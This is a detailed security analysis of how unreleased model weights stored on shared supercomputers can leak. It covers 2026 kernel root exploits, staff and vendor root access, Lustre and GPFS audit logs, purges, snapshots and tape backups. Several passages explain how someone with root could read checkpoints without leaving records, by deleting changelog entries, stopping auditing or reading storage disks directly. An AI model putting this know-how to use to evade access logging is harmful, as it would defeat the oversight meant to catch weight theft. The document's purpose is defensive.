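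GhostLock (CVE-2026-43499), another flaw that gave local users root access, became public in July. According to ITPro, it had been in the kernel since version 2.6.39 in 2011, and developers fixed it in version 7.1. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-010 Locking Subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026) lists versions 6 to 10 of the company's operating system as affected and explains that no setting or module can switch the faulty code off, so only a new kernel fully fixes the flaw. Security teams disagreed on how urgent the threat was. EGI's *Linux kernel vulnerability "GhostLock"* (2026) mentions a working demonstration and a root exploit for at least Android, while OSG's *Linux Kernel rtmutex Local Privilege Escalation (CVE-2026-43499)* (2026), written for American research sites, describes public code that only crashed Android devices.

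EGI issued notices that set deadlines for its sites to install a fix, apply a temporary measure or disable the affected service. Sites that failed to act risked suspension. The first notice was *CRITICAL risk Linux kernel vulnerability* (2026), and the three that followed in May had the same title.

| Flaw | What a local user could do | EGI advisory | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail | Become root | 30 April | 13 May |
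| Dirty Frag | Become root | 8 May | 16 May |
| Fragnesia | Become root | 13 May | 21 May |
| CVE-2026-46333 | Read protected system files | 15 May | 23 May |
| GhostLock | Become root | 8 July | "As soon as possible" |

EGI issued two more deadlines that summer. The first came in late June with its advisory *Linux kernel DirtyClone vulnerability* (2026). EGI (2026) announced the second on 23 July, for a flaw in XFS, a filesystem for local disks. A three-month training run, about as long as that of the larger Apertus model, would have continued through all seven advisories if it had begun when Copy Fail became public.

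Automated tools are a major reason so many flaws surfaced close together. One such tool found GhostLock, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that automated tools also found several other kernel flaws that year. Dave Love, who manages systems for particle physicists at Manchester, credits AI with finding or helping to find the spring's flaws, "especially as variations on a theme", and expects many more (*Addressing Critical Security Issues in Compute Systems*).

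In October, a security programme run by Trend Micro sent six more Linux flaws to public mailing lists before they were fixed. Mascellino (2026), in *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public*, reports that one of them, in code that the Dirty Frag fix had missed, came with a working root exploit. A week later, Anthropic announced that its AI model had written an exploit for CVE-2026-98432, a flaw that let a remote attacker without an account run commands as root on servers that accept a particular type of network connection. Red Hat and Ubuntu still had no fixed kernel on 29 October, according to *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (The Hacker News, 2026). In late November, Fadilpašić (2026), in *Linux users beware*, reported another flaw, which was 12 years old.

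### Closing the machine or keeping it running

After Copy Fail became public, EPFL, a Swiss technical university, disabled all login machines on its clusters while it waited for official patches. It let running jobs continue and searched its logs for signs of an attack. EPFL's *Security Incident* reports no confirmed evidence of data compromise at that stage and warns users that staff might have to reinstall affected systems.

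CINECA likewise suspended logins to Leonardo and its other clusters while it monitored running jobs. Its notice, *Temporary suspension of access to Leonardo, G100, Pitagora, EFGW login nodes*, is undated and does not name the flaw, so it cannot be matched to one of these disclosures.

Closing the login machines keeps new people out, but a job on a compute node has the same powers as a logged-in user, so anyone with a program already running could still have used the flaw. Hamburg University of Technology (TUHH) prevented this by shutting down its whole cluster in May, after the third serious kernel flaw in three weeks. On 18 May it announced that updates had arrived and that the cluster would return later that day (TUHH, *Linux pools and HPC have been shut down*, 2026).

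Manchester's physicists avoided downtime. Love's team found a small program that blocks the faulty component inside a running kernel, and used it to protect every compute node about two hours after first discussing the problem. They found no trace of the exploit in their central logs. Love later removed unneeded kernel modules from the compute nodes and prevented new ones from loading. This is a sensible permanent measure because several of the spring's flaws were in components that compute nodes never use, but it would not have stopped GhostLock.

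Temporary measures can also disrupt users' work. On 17 May, Singapore's national supercomputing centre restricted how programs inspect each other, to block CVE-2026-46333 until a kernel upgrade planned for June. Debuggers stopped working properly, and the centre had to change a setting in one library that programs use to exchange data. NSCC's *[Advisory] MPI, Debugger and Profiler Behavior After CVE-2026-46333 Mitigation* (2026) adds that NCCL, the library most AI training jobs use to connect Nvidia GPUs, needed no change.

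A large training run can cope with a sudden restart better than most jobs because it already saves its state. With a checkpoint every 24 minutes, as on Apertus, an unannounced restart would lose 12 minutes of work on average, plus the downtime. A centre that delays a patch to protect such a run saves very little computation while leaving the weights exposed.

Older machines may not get timely patches. South Africa's Lengau supercomputer suffered a break-in at the end of May 2026, and the science minister blamed vulnerabilities in the "legacy" system. Mzekandaba (2026) reports in *Cause of breach on SA's supercomputer revealed* that some of its components no longer had full support from their makers. Patches for storage servers can also take a long time. IBM's ready-built GPFS storage systems also had the Copy Fail flaw, and IBM released corrected versions on 7 and 10 July, about ten weeks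 after the flaw became public. Until then, IBM advised customers to disable the faulty component and restart the servers one at a time. The delay was less dangerous than it would have been on a login machine, because ordinary users do not normally have accounts on those servers.

### Why a node to oneself is not enough

Suppose an intruder has stolen Ben's account and the centre has not yet patched Copy Fail. The intruder logs in to a client node as Ben and uses the flaw to become root there. In an ordinary Lustre installation, the intruder can then act under any user's UID, even with root squash enabled. This gives the intruder the ability to read or alter every checkpoint on the filesystem, including Anna's with mode 600.

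The standard severity score for Copy Fail, 7.8, assumes that an attacker cannot use the flaw to harm components other than the one that contains it. EGI changed that assumption for its own sites, which raised the score considerably. A shared filesystem is a good reason for the change, since one unpatched client node can expose files that belong to users of all the other nodes.

Many centres reserve whole compute nodes for a single user's job, which prevents another user who becomes root elsewhere from reading the weights in the memory or on the local disks of Anna's nodes. But the checkpoint is on the shared filesystem, which Ben's node also mounts, so the intruder does not need to be on the same machine as Anna or wait until her job is running. A node reserved for Ben may suit an intruder better than a shared one, because no other user is there to notice anything odd. Login machines usually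 remain shared.

A nodemap that limits a job's nodes to its own project's directory does help. Centres that rely on virtual machines to separate tenants also have to patch the virtualisation layer. UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* (2026) lists Januscape, a July flaw that could let a program escape from its virtual machine to the host computer.

Quick patching shortens the period of exposure but cannot undo any attack that has already happened. By July, UW–Madison had recorded public demonstration code for all nine entries on its list and real attacks using two of them, Copy Fail and Bad Epoll. In September, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added three more kernel flaws to its catalogue of flaws used in attacks, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Three Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026). At least one could give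 a local user greater privileges. None of these reports identifies a supercomputer as a victim.

### The record of stolen weights

The reported losses from these break-ins are processor time, credentials and personal details. The largest alleged theft from a supercomputing centre involved research files. An account called FlamingChina offered to sell more than 10 petabytes of data from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, which serves over 6,000 clients. The samples included documents marked "secret" and drawings of weapons. *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers*, a CNN report by Yee, does not mention model weights. CNN could not verify where the data came from, though several experts who examined the samples thought they were genuine.

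The alleged hacker described getting in through a compromised VPN, a service for reaching an internal network from outside, and copying the data to many different machines over about six months. The transfer would have averaged 5 gigabits a second. At that rate, the 140 GB of weights in a 70-billion-parameter model would take less than four minutes to copy. They would make up about one part in 70,000 of the total, so a centre that missed the whole transfer could also miss the theft of one model.

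The alleged theft also became public only because someone advertised the data. A competitor or an intelligence service that wanted to use a model would have no reason to advertise it. The owners would still have their checkpoint, unchanged, and could not tell from the file that someone else had a copy.

Centres that investigated the 2026 flaws looked mainly for traces of the exploits. The lack of such traces at Manchester suggests that the exploit Love's team looked for was not used there, but it does not show who read which files. A centre that does not log reads usually cannot establish afterwards whether anyone copied a checkpoint.

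A simple calculation shows how little reassurance silence offers. Let p be the probability, before looking at the record, that someone has stolen weights from a particular centre. Let d be the chance that such a theft would have come to light. If no theft has come to light, the probability becomes

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

With an illustrative p of 20%, the absence of a known theft lowers the probability of theft to 18% if one theft in ten would come to light, and to about 2% if nine in ten would. Centres that don't log reads are probably much closer to the first case, so a clean record there is very weak evidence that the weights are safe.

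## Administrators, support staff and project leaders

An administrator can read an unreleased model without exploiting a flaw or stealing a key, because permission bits and ACLs do not restrict root. Several other people at a computing centre, and some outside it, have similar access through their jobs.

| Role | What lets them read a checkpoint | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| System administrator | Root on client nodes, which includes acting as any user | Every project |
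| Storage engineer | Root on the storage servers and access to their disks | Every project |
| Vendor engineer | Root that the centre grants for maintenance | Every project on that equipment |
| Support staff | Files that the user opens to them, plus any extra rights from the centre | Usually one project at a time |
| Project leader | Group membership, or help from staff who can override permissions | Their own project |

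Root squash and nodemaps restrict client nodes, so they do not affect an engineer who works on the storage servers. The engineer can attach a Lustre server's disk as if it were an ordinary local disk. *Recent Developments and Lessons from Lustre at the University of Cambridge* (Dawes, 2025) lists this among the options Cambridge's engineers considered when a filesystem would not start. Lustre spreads a large file over many disks, so reading a checkpoint this way would be laborious.

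The people who control a centre's installation system also effectively have root, because anyone who can alter a system image can give themselves root on every machine that receives it. Cambridge, whose users include projects from Britain's national AI research programme, puts new images on its compute nodes every two weeks and has begun to install storage servers the same way. Dawes was more worried about accidents, because the installation system's automatic cleaning step could wipe the storage attached to a server. One of the engineers' remedies is to leave the driver for that storage out of the cleaning image.

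Vendor software can reach every project's files without anyone from the vendor logging in. According to The Stack, a faulty update from Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) in December 2021 deleted almost all files older than 10 days from a large disk store on Kyoto University's supercomputer, when it should have deleted only log files. The university lost 34 million files from 14 research groups, and Silicon Republic's *Software error causes 34m research files to be lost at Kyoto University* (2022) reports that backups could not restore the data of four groups. HPE accepted full responsibility. Software that could delete these files could probably have read them too, so a centre that installs a vendor's updates is trusting the vendor's developers with its users' checkpoints.

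### When staff may open files

OLCF tells users that its employees and authorised vendor staff with root access can read all data on its systems and log in as other users. Staff generally will not discuss a user's data with unauthorised parties or give anyone except a file's owner access to it. They make exceptions if the owner asks to transfer the file, or if they suspect misuse, crime or a security violation.

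These rules limit what information staff may pass on, but do not forbid them to look at it. UT-Battelle, the contractor that runs the laboratory, also reserves the right to open any file and disclose its contents to authorised individuals or investigative agencies, without notice or consent. OLCF makes users responsible for setting suitable access controls, and does not guarantee that these will keep out a malicious person.

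NAISS has a stricter rule for its own staff, some of whom can access all data on Arrhenius. They may do so only if the user specifically asks, for example to solve a technical problem. The main exception is for project leaders, who can get NAISS to help them read a member's files.

System administrators on LUMI can view everything. The User Support Team is separate and does not have full access. This division is sensible because explaining why a job failed seldom requires the model's weights. If Anna needs help from someone without root access, she can copy the error log to a separate directory and share only that. Sharing the whole run directory would also expose the checkpoints.

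LUMI also publishes what ordinary users can find out about each other, including when someone last logged in, which nodes a job is using, where it writes its log, and what jobs ran in the past. An intruder could use this to find out who is running a large training job and where to start looking for its files. LUMI suggests starting the job in a different directory and switching to the data directory inside the job script. If the job has its nodes to itself, this hides the path from other users, but not from administrators.

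The user policies of all three centres lack rules on vetting staff. OLCF's nationality check for projects with health records or arms-related data applies to users. OLCF also refers to "authorized vendor personnel" without explaining how they are authorised. The centres may well have internal rules, but a project that needs assurance about who has root access would have to get it in a contract.

An outsider might also be able to demand a checkpoint as a public record under Swedish law, which gives the public a broad right to see documents that authorities hold. NAISS considers data on Arrhenius exempt because the law excludes material that an authority only stores or processes for someone else. This interpretation dates from a 2017 committee meeting, and NAISS cites the statute but no court ruling to support it.

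### What project leaders can demand

At NAISS, a project's leader and the leader's deputy, or proxy, may access any data in the project directory, including members' personal areas, which are closed to everyone else by default. If file permissions prevent this, staff will help them read or delete files or change their ownership. NAISS reasons that it allocates storage to the project and authorises the leader to manage it. It treats control of the storage as separate from ownership of the intellectual property in the files, and strongly encourages leaders to talk to members before deleting files or changing their ownership.

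A project leader cannot access a user's home directory unless the user agrees. This does little to protect a large model, because a home directory on Arrhenius holds only 30 GiB. If Anna trains a 70-billion-parameter model on Arrhenius, she has to store it where her project's leader can read it.

OLCF gives leaders less help. It generally will not override the permissions on a member's files to give the leader access, and it advises leaders to agree on permissions with members while the project is running. Under the same policy, however, files in Member Work are project data, and OLCF can reassign them to another user if the leader asks. So a leader who was refused access to Anna's checkpoint might still be able to have it transferred to someone else.

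OLCF also reserves the right to transfer a closed account's data to people on "the same or similar project". "Similar" is uncomfortably broad for unreleased weights, because it could include a competing team. Anna should transfer her checkpoints to a named colleague or delete them before she leaves.

The NAISS arrangement suits a training run better in one respect, because the project can recover its checkpoints if the person who made them can no longer be reached. But it makes the leader's account a more valuable target. An intruder who took over that account could ask staff for access to files the account cannot open, so staff should confirm such requests by phone or in person.

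### Recording who opened a checkpoint

Rules about staff access are hard to enforce unless the system records who opens files. Lustre can record this in its changelogs, which are lists of events that the metadata server writes as it handles requests. Each record of an opened file includes the time, the file's internal identifier, the UID and GID, the client node's network address and whether the program asked to read or write.

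An ordinary changelog does not record who opened a file. To record this, an administrator has to enable all event types and register a program to read the log, according to Buisson's 2019 overview in *lustre*. Refused access attempts are also not recorded by default, although Buisson describes these records as useful for finding out who tried to reach some data. A centre can therefore keep changelogs for years and still be unable to tell who opened a checkpoint.

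Even a full changelog shows only that someone opened a file, because the contents come from the data servers. An investigator cannot tell from it whether a program read a few bytes or copied all the weights. The record of an opened file also lacks the file's name, so the investigator has to look it up using the file's identifier. If the project has since deleted the checkpoint, the investigator has to find the name in the record of the file's creation.

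The optional audit log on GPFS is called file audit logging, and IBM still documents it in version 6.0.1. An administrator has to turn it on for each filesystem. It then records every event type by default and keeps the logs for 365 days, according to IBM's *mmaudit command*, which describes version 5.0.4. Each record includes the time, user, group and process, along with the file's permissions and ACL (IBM's *JSON attributes in file audit logging*). After a leak, the permissions show whether the file was open to others at the time.

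IBM's *Introduction to file audit logging* explains that the feature records file access even by root working directly on a node. But the node that handles the operation also generates the record, so an intruder with root there might be able to suppress it. On Lustre, the metadata server writes the record to a changelog, so it is harder to suppress from a client node. An intruder with root on a client node may still be able to delete it afterwards, because centres read and clear changelogs from client nodes.

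Neither system's log is enough to establish whether a read was legitimate. IBM's *File audit logging events' descriptions* shows that on GPFS, a routine inventory of files can count as opening them. Checking a file's integrity can too. When a vendor engineer logs in as Anna and copies her weights, the only clue is the machine's address in the Lustre record. If her training job runs only on certain nodes, anyone who compares the addresses should notice a read from a maintenance machine.

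### What the records cost

Buisson (2017), in *Lustre Audit with Changelogs*, measured the space that audit records need. Reading 10,000 files added 20,000 records, one for opening each file and one for closing it. Buisson recommends allowing 125 bytes per record, so reading a checkpoint of 1,000 files would add about 250 KB to the log. The cost comes from everyone else's activity. If users opened 10,000 files a second across the whole machine, the log would grow by

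10,000 × 2 × 125 bytes = 2.5 MB a second

or 216 GB a day. Lustre reduces this by leaving out some repeated opens and closes of the same file.

Recording a changelog can also slow the filesystem. When Buisson ran the test with 32 client nodes, enough to saturate the metadata server, writing to the changelog became the bottleneck. Buisson suggested putting the log on a separate device or in memory for workloads that open many files. The bottleneck is less likely to affect a training run that writes a few large files, but it might affect other jobs on the same filesystem.

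A filesystem at Cambridge went out of service when a changelog, which the centre used to track how much storage people were using, reached its maximum length. The metadata server could not add records even though its disk had about 1 TB free, and the filesystem would not mount. Attempts to fix it interrupted other filesystems on the same servers. The filesystem mounted overnight, and staff cleared the log.

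Dawes says the log can hold about 400 billion records and takes up about 200 GB when full. These figures cannot both be right, because they would leave half a byte for each record. About 4 billion records would fit much better. At the rate in the example above, a log of that length would fill in a little over two days if the program that collects the records stopped working.

Dawes advises centres to monitor the log and turn on Lustre's automatic clean-up. If a collecting program falls too far behind, the clean-up can drop it and its backlog. This protects the filesystem but can leave a gap in the audit trail, so a centre that relies on the trail should also set an alarm for when collection stops.

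GPFS logs also take up space. In April 2020 a customer asked IBM to delete expired audit logs automatically, and IBM's *Spectrum Scale* (2020) lists the request as "Not under consideration".

### Whether staff could alter the records

Someone with root can interfere with both systems:

| Action | Lustre | GPFS |
|---|---|---|
| Stop recording | Possible | Possible, but the system log notes it |
| Record fewer types of event | Possible | Possible |
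| Leave part of the system out | Chosen client nodes | Chosen filesets |
| Delete existing records | Possible with one command | Blocked until the expiry date, which root can change in the default mode |

Deleting Lustre changelog records is part of normal operation. In *Auditing Lustre file system*, Arefin (2023) ran a small test on four virtual machines that collected new records every five seconds, copied them to a database and cleared the originals. The database then held the only copy, so anyone who could edit it could remove evidence of a read. The remedy is to send the records to a machine that the storage administrators cannot change. An engineer who read the disks directly would still leave no changelog entry, because the metadata server would never receive a request.

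GPFS protects its logs better. It lets nodes add to the current log but not rewrite it, then locks each finished log until its expiry date. A centre can also choose a "compliant" mode, which IBM (2016) recommends for locked files because it prevents anyone from deleting them early or shortening their retention period. By default an administrator could still delete the entire filesystem, but users would notice that at once.

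Turning off GPFS auditing leaves the old records in place and creates an entry in the system log, according to IBM's *Disabling file audit logging on a file system*. IBM's *Audit messages for cluster configuration changes* states that GPFS sends messages about such changes to the system log by default. Root can normally edit that log on the machine where it is stored, so the log also needs a copy elsewhere. Centres should check which machines the auditing covers, because GPFS version 5.0.5 did not audit nodes running SUSE's enterprise Linux, according to IBM's *Requirements, limitations, and support for file audit logging*.

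### How much trust the staff need

The case for broad staff access is mostly practical. Staff cannot restore lost files from tape, move petabytes to new disks or repair a filesystem that will not mount if they have to ask each owner for permission. A team in the middle of a training run depends on them to do this quickly. Administrators are also few and have an employer who can discipline them, whereas a public machine may have thousands of users at hundreds of institutions.

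But the honesty of the staff does not protect a project if someone steals an administrator's account. A stolen user account exposes one person's projects, while a stolen administrator account can expose all of them. The earlier illustration, in which each account has a 1% chance of compromise in a year, can include the administrators. With n project members who can read the weights and k people with root, the chance that an intruder gets at least one suitable account is

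1 − 0.99ⁿ⁺ᵏ

| People who can read the weights | No root accounts counted | Ten people with root |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 14% |
| 100 | 63% | 67% |

A project with a hundred readers should therefore shrink its own group first. Once only five people can read the weights, most of the remaining risk comes from the centre's root accounts, and the project cannot reduce that risk by changing permissions. The real chance that an administrator's account is compromised could be lower than 1%, because staff may protect their accounts better, or higher, because attackers have more to gain from them.

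The centre can reduce that risk by giving root to fewer people. With three root accounts instead of ten, the figure for the small project falls from 14% to about 8%. Vendor engineers need root only while working on a fault, so the centre can disable their accounts the rest of the time. MIT's supercomputing centre gives support staff tools with limited privileges. A project can also encrypt its checkpoints so that someone with root on the storage servers cannot read them.

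## Purges, snapshots and tape copies

Supercomputing centres automatically delete old files from scratch storage and copy files from other areas to tape in case someone loses them. A checkpoint deleted from the directory where a user saved it can therefore still exist in a snapshot, on tape or in the project's shared space. Anyone who can restore one of those copies can read the model.

### How a purge works

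A filesystem keeps three timestamps for each file. The access time (atime) updates when a program reads the file, and the modification time (mtime) updates when its contents change. The change time (ctime) updates when the file's contents, owner or permissions change. Purge software uses these timestamps to find files that nobody is using.

OLCF wrote its own purge software for Orion, the Lustre filesystem of the Frontier supercomputer, because the leading open-source tool relied on a database that was too slow for billions of files. George, Brumgard and colleagues (2023) describe the replacement in *PoliMOR*, and Frenza, Mohr and colleagues (2026) report on its use in *Data Management Practices on Large Multi-Tier Lustre Filesystems*. It consists of small programs, called agents, that send each other messages:

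1. A scan agent works through the directories and collects each file's path, owner, size and timestamps.
2. A policy agent compares these details with the centre's rules. On Orion, a file qualifies for deletion only if all three timestamps are more than 90 days old.
3. A purge agent looks up the file's timestamps again. If they match the first set, it deletes the file.

A Cray User Group (CUG) presentation describes much the same sequence for purges in general and warns that scanning a large filesystem can take days. In a test by George and colleagues, three scan agents and three purge agents took up to an hour and a half to process 10 million files. Orion can hold 10 billion files, so one pass over a full Orion at that speed would take up to about two months. The centre therefore needs far more scanning capacity than the test used. A file can also stay readable for some time after it qualifies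 for deletion.

The purge agents delete files with the Unix command `rm`, which removes a file's name and frees its space but does not overwrite its contents. Other users cannot read the freed space through Lustre, but someone with direct access to the disks might recover pieces of a checkpoint until new files overwrite them.

PoliMOR keeps file details only briefly. Other purge tools use a permanent database, as CSCS does according to *CSCS site report* (Passerini, 2024). Such a database lists the names and locations of every user's checkpoints, so it needs protection too.

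### Why old files survive

Orion's purge agent does not delete a file if its timestamps differ between two lookups. The scan agents use a quick lookup that puts less load on the filesystem, and a full lookup follows before deletion. Frenza and colleagues had assumed that mismatches would be rare but found that they happen more often than expected.

Restriping, which spreads a file's data over a different set of disks, is a major cause of mismatched timestamps. Staff restripe large files that have ended up on Orion's flash drives, and this leaves the files with mismatched change times. A big checkpoint saved with the wrong settings is a likely candidate for restriping. The engineers also found mismatched access and modification times on old files that nobody had restriped.

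Later passes remove some of these files. Oak Ridge also runs a second copy of the software that sweeps a project several times, and its engineers plan to use the full lookup from the start. They don't say how many old files remain. Projects can get temporary exemptions, which keep the purge from deleting any old checkpoints in the exempted area.

Restricting a file's permissions can postpone its deletion. Suppose Anna finds a forgotten checkpoint on Orion with mode 644 and changes it to 600. The change updates the file's ctime, so under the three-timestamp rule the file stays for another 90 days. Purdue University's *Scratch File Purging* describes a different rule, which counts only reads and changes to the contents, so changing a file's name or permissions doesn't postpone its deletion.

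Purges at CSCS and Oak Ridge leave directories in place. Anyone who can list the parent directory can still tell from a name like `hospital-70b/step-250000` what a team was training and how far it got. OLCF forbids sensitive information in file names and job names, and a team with a confidential project should apply the same rule to directory names.

Before each cleaning round, CSC compiles a list of the files it will remove, according to its *Managing data on supercomputer scratch disks*. This list is another record of file names. Only project members can read their project's list, but it remains available after the files are gone.

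### How long files stay on scratch

Purge limits vary between centres. CINECA's *Leonardo* announces that files older than 40 days will be deleted from that machine's scratch filesystem, while NSCC's *Data Management and Retention Policy* sets a limit of 30 days without access at Singapore's national centre.

| Centre | Storage | Time before a file qualifies for deletion |
|---|---|---|
| CSCS | Iopsstor scratch (flash) | 14 days |
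| CSCS | Capstor scratch (hard disk) | 30 days |
| NSCC | Scratch | 30 days |
| CINECA | Leonardo scratch | 40 days |
| Purdue University | Scratch | 60 days on most clusters, 30 on one |
| OLCF | Orion | 90 days |
| CSC | Scratch, for projects with a quota of 5 TiB or more | 90 days |
| CSC | Scratch, for projects with a smaller quota | 180 days |
| LUMI | Scratch and flash | No automatic deletion |

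*Loading training data on LUMI* (2025), a training note from October, explains that despite LUMI's size, its operators had not needed to clean up because the storage was empty enough. The operators tell users that they might start if space runs short, with at least three months' notice. Until then, a checkpoint that nobody deletes stays on scratch for the life of the project.

Computing centres also do not always enforce their published limits. NLR's *Cleanup of Kestrel Scratch Directories* (2026), a notice from a US national laboratory, asks users to delete files by hand until automated purging resumes. CINECA stopped cleaning scratch on its Galileo100 cluster for a time. It resumed with a 60-day limit for two weeks before returning to 40 days, according to CINECA's *Galileo100*.

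Files can also disappear early. When a CSCS scratch filesystem is more than 60% full, the centre asks users to remove data. Above 80%, staff start deleting files and directories without further notice.

### Why a purge does not keep a model secret

Centres purge scratch to free space and keep it fast. CSCS warns that Lustre becomes severely slower for everyone when it is more than 80% full, and CSC has promised its projects more scratch space than its disks can hold. LUMI went without a purge because its disks had room, which suggests that these purges are not meant to protect confidential files.

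A file stays readable until it is deleted, and each read postpones its deletion. If Ben copies Anna's checkpoint from Capstor on day 29, the original stays for another 30 days. Anna can run `stat -c %x` to see when someone last read the file, and if no one on her team was working then, she has reason to investigate. But the filesystem records only the latest access time, not who read the file, and her own next read overwrites that time.

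Purges are still useful for removing copies that a project has lost track of, such as those in the scratch directory of a student who has left. They matter less for the routine checkpoints of a large run, because a team that saves as often as Apertus did has to delete most of its checkpoints within days, long before a 30-day purge would.

The deadline also encourages people to make copies. CSCS expects users to move important results to Store, and CINECA suggests other areas on Leonardo or storage outside the cluster. CSCS forbids refreshing timestamps to avoid the deadline and scans for it, and CINECA prohibits it in its *FINAL REMINDER*.

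CSCS's machine learning platform also has a "datacache", a fast storage area shared by a whole project. CSCS does not purge it or back it up, and a project has to request it. A large project can have up to 1 TB there without special justification, enough for seven sets of 16-bit weights from a 70-billion-parameter model. The area is meant for training data, but a checkpoint left there stays until someone deletes it.

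### Snapshots and old permissions

A snapshot is a read-only view of a filesystem at an earlier moment. Users can recover a file they deleted by mistake by copying it from the snapshot, usually found in a hidden directory. The GPFS cluster at Queen Mary University of London (QMUL) takes a snapshot every night at 23:00 and keeps it for a week. According to QMUL's *Backups and snapshots*, files in a snapshot have the same permissions as the originals had, so users can restore their own files with an ordinary copy command.

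Correcting a file's permissions does not change them in existing snapshots. Suppose Monday night's snapshot captured Anna's checkpoint with mode 644, in a directory that other users could enter. On Tuesday she notices and changes the mode to 600. Ben can no longer open the current file, but he can open Monday's snapshot and copy the model until that snapshot expires the following Monday. Anna cannot correct the old permissions because the snapshot is read-only.

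Anna would have to ask the administrators to delete the snapshot. They may be reluctant, because QMUL's snapshots cover the whole filesystem and deleting one would also remove other users' recovery copies. If she had instead given Ben access through a project group, removing him from the group should also close the snapshot to him, since the system compares the old file's group with his current memberships.

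QMUL's snapshots include scratch, so a deleted checkpoint can remain in them for up to a week. A run that keeps only its latest checkpoint may leave seven older versions in the snapshots, one from each night.

Other centres cover different areas and keep snapshots for different periods. The University of Cantabria's *Data Storage* lists Lustre project directories among the areas where administrators can recover files. Idaho National Laboratory's *High Performance Computing* describes a much longer schedule, with hourly snapshots during the day as well as weekly and monthly ones.

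| Centre | Areas with snapshots | How long they last |
|---|---|---|
| QMUL | Home, project storage and scratch | 7 days |
| CSCS | Home only | 7 days |
| OLCF | User Home and Project Home | Hourly ones for 24 hours, daily ones for 7 days; also weekly ones |
| University of Cantabria | Several areas, including Lustre project directories | 10 days |
| INL | HPC storage systems | Hourly ones for 8 days, weekly ones for 31 days, monthly ones for 17 weeks |

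At CSCS and OLCF, snapshots are unlikely to contain a large model because each home area holds only 50 GB, though that is enough for the 16-bit weights of a model with 25 billion parameters. At Idaho, a checkpoint that exists for only an hour on a Friday evening could remain recoverable for four months if a snapshot is taken during that hour.

### Copies on tape

Tape is slow but cheap, so centres use it for copies they hope never to need. Backup software usually copies new and changed files once a day. CSCS does this for Store and keeps the three most recent copies of each file. The Ohio Supercomputer Center's policy *Project Filesystem Storage* (2022) provides for keeping up to 14 versions of a project file and retaining deleted or overwritten data for 90 days.

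| Centre | What goes to tape | Versions | How long a deleted file stays recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSCS | Store | Up to 3 | Not specified |
| OSC | Project directories | Up to 14 | 90 days |
| QMUL | Home and project storage | Daily changes | 3 months |

The number of versions matters if a team keeps its newest checkpoint under a fixed name. Suppose a script copies the current model over a file called "latest" in project space every evening. The directory never contains more than one model, but CSCS's tapes would hold the last three and OSC's could hold the last 14, each a working model from a different day of training. For a 70-billion-parameter model, 14 sets of 16-bit weights come to about 2 TB.

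A team can avoid this by keeping temporary checkpoints on storage that is not backed up, such as scratch at CSCS. Teams should copy a checkpoint to backed-up project space only if they want to keep it for months, and should then assume that they cannot delete every copy themselves.

### Who can bring a file back

Users can copy files out of a snapshot themselves, but they normally have to ask staff for anything on tape. At CSCS, a user opens a service desk ticket with the file's full path and a date, and staff restore the latest backup from before that date. The example path in the CSCS guide is on scratch, which has no backup, so it is presumably a mistake. QMUL asks for file names and the last known access times.

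Restore requests need careful checking because an intruder who has stolen Ben's account might ask for a checkpoint that Ben could never open, or one that the project deleted months ago. OSC lets only a project's leader, its administrator or the data's owner request changes to a file's attributes, and requires a justification. For restores, its policy states only that "users" may ask. Staff may well apply the same checks in practice, but they should at least confirm that the requester had access to the original.

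Permissions are a second risk. Backup software normally saves a file's owner and mode and restores them with its contents. If the last tape copy dates from before Anna changed her checkpoint from 644 to 600, the restored file would be readable by everyone again, unless its directory blocks access. The guides from CSCS, OSC and QMUL do not specify how tape restores treat modes and ACLs. Anna can avoid the problem by asking staff to restore the file into a directory with mode 700, then checking the file's permissions before moving it.

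The purge can also delete files that a user has just restored. The `tar` command, which unpacks bundled files, normally keeps their old timestamps. On CSCS scratch, a checkpoint from last year could therefore qualify for deletion as soon as Anna unpacks it. The centre recommends an option that sets the timestamps to the present, which gives the unpacked copy a full 30 days before it qualifies for deletion.

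### Archives

A backup duplicates files still in use, while an archive holds data that users deliberately store for the long term. Oak Ridge's archive, Kronos, stores files on disk and automatically copies them to tape unless they are larger than 45 TB, which is far above the size of a 70-billion-parameter model's checkpoint. The default quota of 200 TB per project would hold about 200 full checkpoints of a model that size, including Adam's optimizer state.

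Kronos is safer than Orion in one respect. Frontier's compute nodes cannot reach it, so someone who gained root on a compute node could not read archived checkpoints directly. Users have to access Kronos through separate data transfer nodes or the Globus service.

In other respects the exposure is the same or greater. Kronos has no purge, so a checkpoint stays until someone deletes it or the project ends. Its areas are arranged like the work areas on Orion, including one that every OLCF user can read. Projects under export control get no space on Kronos.

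Oak Ridge shut down its previous archive, HPSS, on 31 January 2025 and can no longer retrieve what users left there. OLCF does not explain what happened to the tapes. Anyone with a suitable drive could still read any unencrypted tape that has not been erased or destroyed.

### After a project ends

Most centres give projects time to collect their data after they end. On CSCS's machine learning platform, members lose access to the processors when the project ends but can still use the storage for 90 days, according to CSCS's *Machine Learning Platform project policies*. During that time they can read and copy the project's checkpoints, and fewer people are likely to be watching.

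| Centre | What happens to project data | Time until deletion |
|---|---|---|
| OSC, non-academic projects | Hidden from users for a week, then a month in the archive | About 5 weeks |
| CSCS | Members can still read it | About 3 months |
| LUMI | Members can still read it | 90 days |
| OLCF | Kept in areas without a purge | At least 90 days |
| NSCC | On the system for 30 days, then 5 months in the archive | About 6 months |
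| CINECA, Leonardo's FAST area | Kept without a backup | Up to 6 months |
| OSC, academic projects | Hidden from users for a month, then 6 months in the archive | About 7 months |

OSC's approach protects unreleased weights better than its long retention period suggests. The centre first disconnects the data so that ordinary users cannot see it, then keeps it for months in case the project resumes. Staff can still recover it, but former members and anyone who has stolen their accounts cannot open it without their help.

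CSCS also turns off a project's backup as soon as the project expires. It says no backup will be available after the final removal of the data. Users therefore can't recover anything after that, but this doesn't establish when the existing tape copies are erased.

### What deletion means on tape

A tape drive writes data in sequence along the tape, so backup software cannot easily erase one file in the middle. The software usually removes the file from its catalogue and reuses the tape once most of the other contents have expired. Until then, someone with the cartridge and a drive might be able to recover the data, even though a user cannot get it back through a support ticket.

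OSC defines permanent deletion as removing the data and all its backups from its filesystems so that nobody can recover them. This is a stronger commitment than most centres publish, but the definition doesn't specify whether OSC overwrites the tapes, destroys them or only removes the catalogue entries.

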